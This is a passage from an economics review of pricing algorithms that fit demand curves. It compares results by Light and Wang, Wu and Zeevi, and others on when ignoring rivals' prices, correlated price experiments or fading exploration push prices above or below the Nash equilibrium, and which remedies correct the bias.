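The last condition matters most. For linear demand and nonnegative conjectures, it requires Σ_j (1 + 3A_ij)b_ij to be less than 2b_i for every seller i, where b_i is the effect of the seller's own price on its sales and b_ij the effect of rival j's. The duopoly meets it for every correlation below 1. For logit demand with equal price sensitivities and no conjectures, the condition holds if every seller's market share stays below 60 per cent at all allowed prices. When the condition fails, prices may not converge, but each seller's expected adjustment still has the same sign as its marginal revenue under the conjectures.

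If the price experiments each seller can see are uncorrelated with those it cannot see, all the conjectures are zero and prices converge to Nash equilibrium. This covers sellers who see every rival's price, even if all the experiments are correlated, and sellers who see no rival's price but randomise independently. Demand shocks that hit all sellers at once do not prevent convergence in either case, because the experiments do not depend on them.

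The convergence rate follows from balancing two errors. Curvature in the true demand function causes an error of order δ in the fitted line, and random demand shocks cause an error of order 1/(δ√I) in its slope. The two errors are of the same order when δ is of order I^(−1/4). With that choice, the mean squared distance from the limit after T rounds is of order T^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as for sellers who estimate gradients from single payoffs.

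This result requires batches to grow geometrically, but not too quickly. If each batch is b times as long as the previous one, the estimation error falls by a factor of b^(1/4) per batch, and the regular prices must approach their limit at least that fast. In the duopoly with independent experiments and u = 1, each batch brings prices at least four times closer to the limit, so b can be as large as 256. With a correlation of 0.5, each batch is guaranteed to bring them only two times closer, so b can be at most 16.

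### Seeing some rivals but not others

Light and Wang show that prices can drop below the Nash level when sellers see only some of their rivals' prices, even if every pair of experiments is positively correlated. Prices therefore may not fall steadily towards Nash as sellers see more of their rivals' prices.

Suppose a third seller joins the market, and each seller's demand is 1 minus its own price plus a quarter of each rival's price. The Nash price is still 2/3. One seller is large and the other two are small. The large seller's experiments have a correlation of 0.8 with those of each small seller, and the small sellers' experiments have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. If no seller sees its rivals' prices, the small sellers end up charging 0.84 and the large one 0.89.

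Now let the large seller see both rivals, while the small sellers see the large seller's price but not each other's. Each small seller's conjecture about the other is

(0.4 − 0.8 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.8²) = −0.67.

Prices settle at 0.61 for the small sellers and 0.65 for the large one. The conjecture is negative because it is based on comparing rounds in which the large seller charged the same price. In those rounds, if one small seller's price is up, the other's is probably down, so raising prices looks worse to each small seller than it really is. This pattern could arise if the large seller's experiments roughly followed the average of the small sellers' experiments.

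### One demand curve for the whole history

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, let sellers keep all their data. After every round, each seller refits a linear demand function to its entire history and charges the price that looks best, plus a random perturbation that is independent across sellers. "Oblivious" sellers include only their own price in the function, while "informed" sellers include everyone's. An informed seller predicts its rivals' next prices using the average of their past prices.

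An oblivious seller has to vary its price for two reasons. First, as with a monopolist, random demand shocks from the early rounds may permanently distort its estimates unless the total variation in its price grows faster than log n · log log n over n rounds. Second, its demand estimates leave out its rival's price, which requires much more variation.

Wu and Zeevi show that if total variation exceeds this first threshold but grows more slowly than n by some logarithmic factors, each seller's average price converges to a random limit. The average converges because a new price moves it only by the distance between the two divided by n, and limited variation keeps the sum of these moves finite. The limit is random because it depends on how correlated the sellers' prices have been, which differs from run to run.

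In the simulated duopoly, seller i's demand is 2.5 − p_i + 0.4p_j, so the Nash price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08. Prices are limited to between 0.5 and 2.5. In three runs of 10,000 rounds, with a perturbation variance of 0.025/√(n+1), prices ended near Nash in one run, near the monopoly price in another and in between in the third. In runs of 80,000 rounds, both sellers' variances fell like n^(−0.85). The two sellers' average prices were usually close to each other, and most were above Nash.

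Independent perturbations are too small compared with the sellers' joint movements to keep their prices from becoming correlated. If both prices drift down together and stay a small distance g below their past averages, each round adds about g² to their summed covariance, which therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds n. Perturbations whose variance falls like 1/√n add independent variation that grows only like √n. A long drift towards the Nash price therefore correlates the two prices, and this correlation stops the drift.

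This also explains why Light and Wang's sellers can reach Nash equilibrium with experiments that shrink to zero. Their regular prices stay fixed within a batch and they discard earlier batches, so joint price movements never enter the regression. The oblivious sellers get trapped because their experiments fade while they keep using old data.

### A race to explore

High prices became rare in Wu and Zeevi's simulations when one seller explored far more than the other. In one set of runs, the variance of the first seller's perturbations fell like n^(−0.2) and the second's like n^(−0.9), and average prices clustered around Nash. The bias in seller 1's slope estimate depends on the covariance of the two prices divided by the variance of seller 1's price. This ratio is at most the standard deviation of seller 2's price divided by that of seller 1's. Over 80,000 rounds, the first seller's schedule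 adds about 500 times as much variation as the second's, so the ratio is at most 0.045 if the perturbations account for most of the variation.

They prove more generally that if one seller's total variation outgrows everyone else's, that seller's price converges to its best response to the others' long-run average prices. That seller's dynamic regret grows more slowly than T, while the other sellers' regret grows in proportion to T unless their biases happen to cancel.

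Wu and Zeevi infer that oblivious sellers will try to out-explore each other until all of them experiment at a constant rate. This is an economic argument, not a theorem about sellers who choose how much to explore, and it relies on sellers caring about regret, which is measured with the rival's price held fixed. In the running example, suppose both sellers charge 0.8 because each has a conjecture of 0.5. If one of them explores enough to remove its own bias while the other's conjecture stays the same, the explorer's price falls to 0.692 and the rival's to 0.769. The explorer's regret disappears, but its earnings fall from 0.480 to 0.479, before counting the cost of exploring.

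### Constant exploration

If oblivious sellers never reduce their exploration, prices converge to Nash equilibrium, apart from the perturbations themselves. Wu and Zeevi prove this when

κ = γ̄LC/M < 1.

γ̄ measures the strength of the effects of rivals' prices, and L measures how sharply a seller's price reacts to the seller's estimates. C is the largest possible length of the vector (1, p) that enters the regression. M measures the strength of exploration, and is roughly ν²/(1 + p²) for small perturbations with variance ν². Exploration must be strong enough to outweigh the feedback through the omitted prices.

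The condition is far stricter than necessary. In the running duopoly example, κ is at least 2.5 however widely the sellers vary their prices between 0 and 1, so the theorem never applies. Wu and Zeevi simulated 18 markets with three to ten sellers and κ between about 10 and 100, and in every one the revenue lost per round through wrong estimates shrank like 1/n. They also derive a differential equation for the long-run averages, variances and covariances of prices. Its only rest point is the Nash equilibrium, and paths that start nearby converge to it for any κ.

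But convergence can take a very long time. Suppose two sellers in the running duopoly have settled at 0.9 after 1,000 rounds and then experiment with a standard deviation of 0.05. A rough solution of the differential equation puts their prices at 0.79 after 10,000 rounds and 0.73 after 100,000. Convergence is slow because the old data lose influence only in proportion to the length of the record, and because the slow decline in both prices keeps adding to the correlation between them.

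Constant exploration also reduces revenue indefinitely. A seller at the Nash price loses |β|ν² per round, where β is its own-price slope and ν is the standard deviation of its price experiments. With ν = 0.05, each seller in the duopoly loses about half a per cent of its profit.

Informed sellers avoid this permanent loss. When all sellers are informed, they can reduce the variance of their price experiments like 1/√n, and their prices still converge to the Nash equilibrium. Each seller's regret is then at most of order √T log T. The proof assumes a limit on cross-price effects that always holds with two or three sellers.

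### The game between modelling strategies

Wu and Zeevi then treat the choice of model as a game. Each seller chooses either to be oblivious and explore constantly, or to be informed and let its exploration fade. They simulated this game with demand 2.5 − p_i + 0.6p_j and prices up to 3.5, using 200 runs of 60,000 rounds for each case. Each seller earns 3.19 per round when both charge the Nash price and 3.91 when both charge the monopoly price.

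| Sellers | Revenue of seller 1 | Revenue of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both oblivious, exploration variance 0.20 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Both oblivious, exploration variance 0.05 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Seller 1 oblivious (variance 0.10), seller 2 informed | 3.09 | 3.19 |
| Both informed | 3.19 | 3.19 |

An informed seller earns the Nash revenue in the long run, whatever its rival does, and an oblivious seller earns less because it keeps experimenting. Being informed is therefore the dominant choice, and the only equilibrium is for every seller to be informed. The same holds with more than two sellers.

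In the second row, two oblivious sellers earned 3.16 on average. At the Nash price, they should lose 0.05 to exploration and earn 3.14. They probably earned more because prices were above Nash for part of the 60,000 rounds, an effect the limit leaves out.

### Imitation and slow responses

Two other papers find that oblivious sellers reach the Nash price, then examine what can push prices above it. Both assume linear demand and symmetric sellers. Lin and Sarıtaç (2025), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, study two sellers who each fit a demand line to their own data. According to Baek and colleagues, Lin and Sarıtaç derive a stability condition that guarantees convergence to Nash, and find that correlated exploration and unequal response times can raise prices.

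The running duopoly suggests how response times could matter. If one seller rarely changes its price and the other reacts quickly, the slow seller is in the same position as the curve-fitter whose rival had fully adjusted to each of its prices, so it also ends up at 0.714. This can happen even if the two sellers don't experiment in step.

In *Driven to Collusion*, Yang, Gao and Wang (2026) let sellers perturb their prices in every round. Independent perturbations alone lead to Nash prices, according to Baek and colleagues, while sellers who imitate each other end up with higher prices. Imitation plausibly raises prices through the same correlation between experiments. If two sellers with equal regular prices experiment independently, except that one copies the other's price in a fifth of the rounds, their experiments have a correlation of 0.2. In the running duopoly example, both prices then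 settle at 0.714.

### Does ignoring rivals raise prices?

Baek and colleagues conclude that sellers who ignore rivals' prices often end up pricing above Nash without any coordination. Wu and Zeevi conclude that ignoring rivals does not reliably lead to such prices, and describe high prices as "failures to learn" rather than emergent collusion. The two papers are mathematically compatible, since both find that sellers who ignore rivals' prices and experiment too little can settle at prices far above Nash. Wu and Zeevi present Baek and colleagues' paper as complementing their analysis of that case.

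They disagree about which assumptions describe real sellers. For Baek and colleagues, the exploration phase represents data a seller already has, so nobody chooses how much to explore, and the race to explore never starts. They could also answer that the return to Nash under constant exploration is too slow to matter when demand changes every few months. In their simulations, by contrast, rents rose above Nash within five rounds.

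Wu and Zeevi would answer that a seller who stops experimenting is using a bad method and has a reason to change it. They also argue that high prices require all sellers to explore similarly, which is unlikely without coordination. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, since they compare equal exploration schedules with a pair that differ by a factor of about 500. Baek and colleagues' main theorem allows sellers to explore with different variances, as long as their average prices lie on the same side of their best responses. Bichler and colleagues found that high prices survived only when both sellers used the same bandit algorithm, which is better evidence that symmetry matters, but their sellers do not fit demand curves.

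Light and Wang's results support neither position fully. Prices converge to the Nash equilibrium when sellers who ignore rivals' prices randomise independently within batches. If the sellers' experiments are correlated, prices can end up above the Nash level, or below it when sellers see some rivals' prices. Because the correlation never fades in their model, more data or exploration does not correct the price. None of these papers establishes how often real sellers' experiments are correlated.

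### Does ignoring rivals pay?

In Wu and Zeevi's game, the effect of ignoring rivals' prices depends on how sellers explore. Oblivious sellers there must explore constantly because they keep all their data. With Light and Wang's batches and independent experiments, the expected squared distance from Nash falls like T^(−1/2), so the total revenue lost over T rounds is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Informed sellers do no better in order of magnitude. An oblivious seller who discards old data therefore has no permanent loss, which weakens the main argument for collecting rivals' prices.

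If experiments are correlated, sellers can gain or lose by looking at rivals' prices. Light and Wang show with two-seller examples that neither choice is always better. The running duopoly illustrates this, with long-run profits per round after the experiments have become negligible:

| Correlation of experiments | Both ignore | Ignores a rival who looks | Looks at a rival who ignores | Both look |
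|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.463 | 0.446 | 0.460 | 0.444 |
| 0.9 | 0.499 | 0.423 | 0.517 | 0.444 |

At a correlation of 0.25, each seller earns more by ignoring its rival's price, whatever the rival does. At 0.9, each earns more by looking at it, but both end up earning less than if neither had looked. The break-even point is close to 0.5. A small positive bias makes a seller price slightly too high, which draws its rival's price up and earns the seller more than the error loses. A large positive bias makes the seller price so high that its rival undercuts it and takes the gain.

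A fast rival has a similar effect. Wu and Zeevi consider an informed seller who knows its oblivious rival's next price exactly, including the perturbation. In the market with demand 2.5 − p_i + 0.6p_j, the informed seller earned 3.41 and the oblivious one 3.14, compared with the Nash revenue of 3.19. They take this as a further reason to be informed. But the oblivious seller's exploration variance was 0.10, and it would earn about 3.22 without the revenue lost to exploration. With a variance below about 0.04, it would earn more than the Nash revenue, which is what it could expect if it were informed too and its rival kept its perfect forecast.

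### Comparing the remedies

Each of the three remedies removes a different part of the bias. In the table, two sellers start out ignoring each other's prices, and then one of them adopts the remedy.

| Remedy | Correlated experiments | Joint price changes in old data | Lasting cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the rival's price in the model | no longer bias this seller | no longer bias this seller | collecting the prices |
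| Randomise independently and use only the latest batch | no longer bias either seller | no longer bias this seller | none, since experiments can shrink |
| Randomise independently for ever and keep all data | no longer bias either seller | lose influence slowly | reduced profit in every round |

Including rivals' prices works only if the model contains the rivals that matter. A seller on one marketplace may see the prices of other sellers there but miss those of local shops or other websites. The three-seller example shows that including only some rivals can replace a bias towards high prices with one towards low prices. The prices must also vary somewhat independently, because the regression cannot separate the effects of two sellers' prices that always move together.

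A seller can randomise its prices without any information about rivals, but the randomisation has to be independent of everything they do in the same round. If a rival changes its regular price halfway through a batch, the seller's estimates become noisier but not biased. They do become biased if a rival reacts to each experiment as it happens, and the seller could remove that bias only by observing the rival's price.

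Sustained exploration does not remove the bias caused by correlated experiments. If both sellers keep experimenting forever and their experiments have a correlation of 0.5, their prices converge to 0.8 instead of the Nash price of 2/3. The advantage of sustained exploration is that sellers who already fit a curve to all their data can adopt it without changing anything else.

The remedies also differ in their effect when only one seller adopts them. With a correlation of 0.5, a seller who starts to include its rival's price lowers its own price from 0.8 to 0.692 but its rival's only to 0.769, because the rival's estimate stays biased. A seller who randomises independently corrects both estimates, and both prices fall to 2/3. A regulator who could change only one seller's method would therefore get lower prices from independent randomisation. The seller would earn a higher profit by including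 the rival's price (0.479) than by randomising (0.444), and slightly more by changing nothing (0.480).
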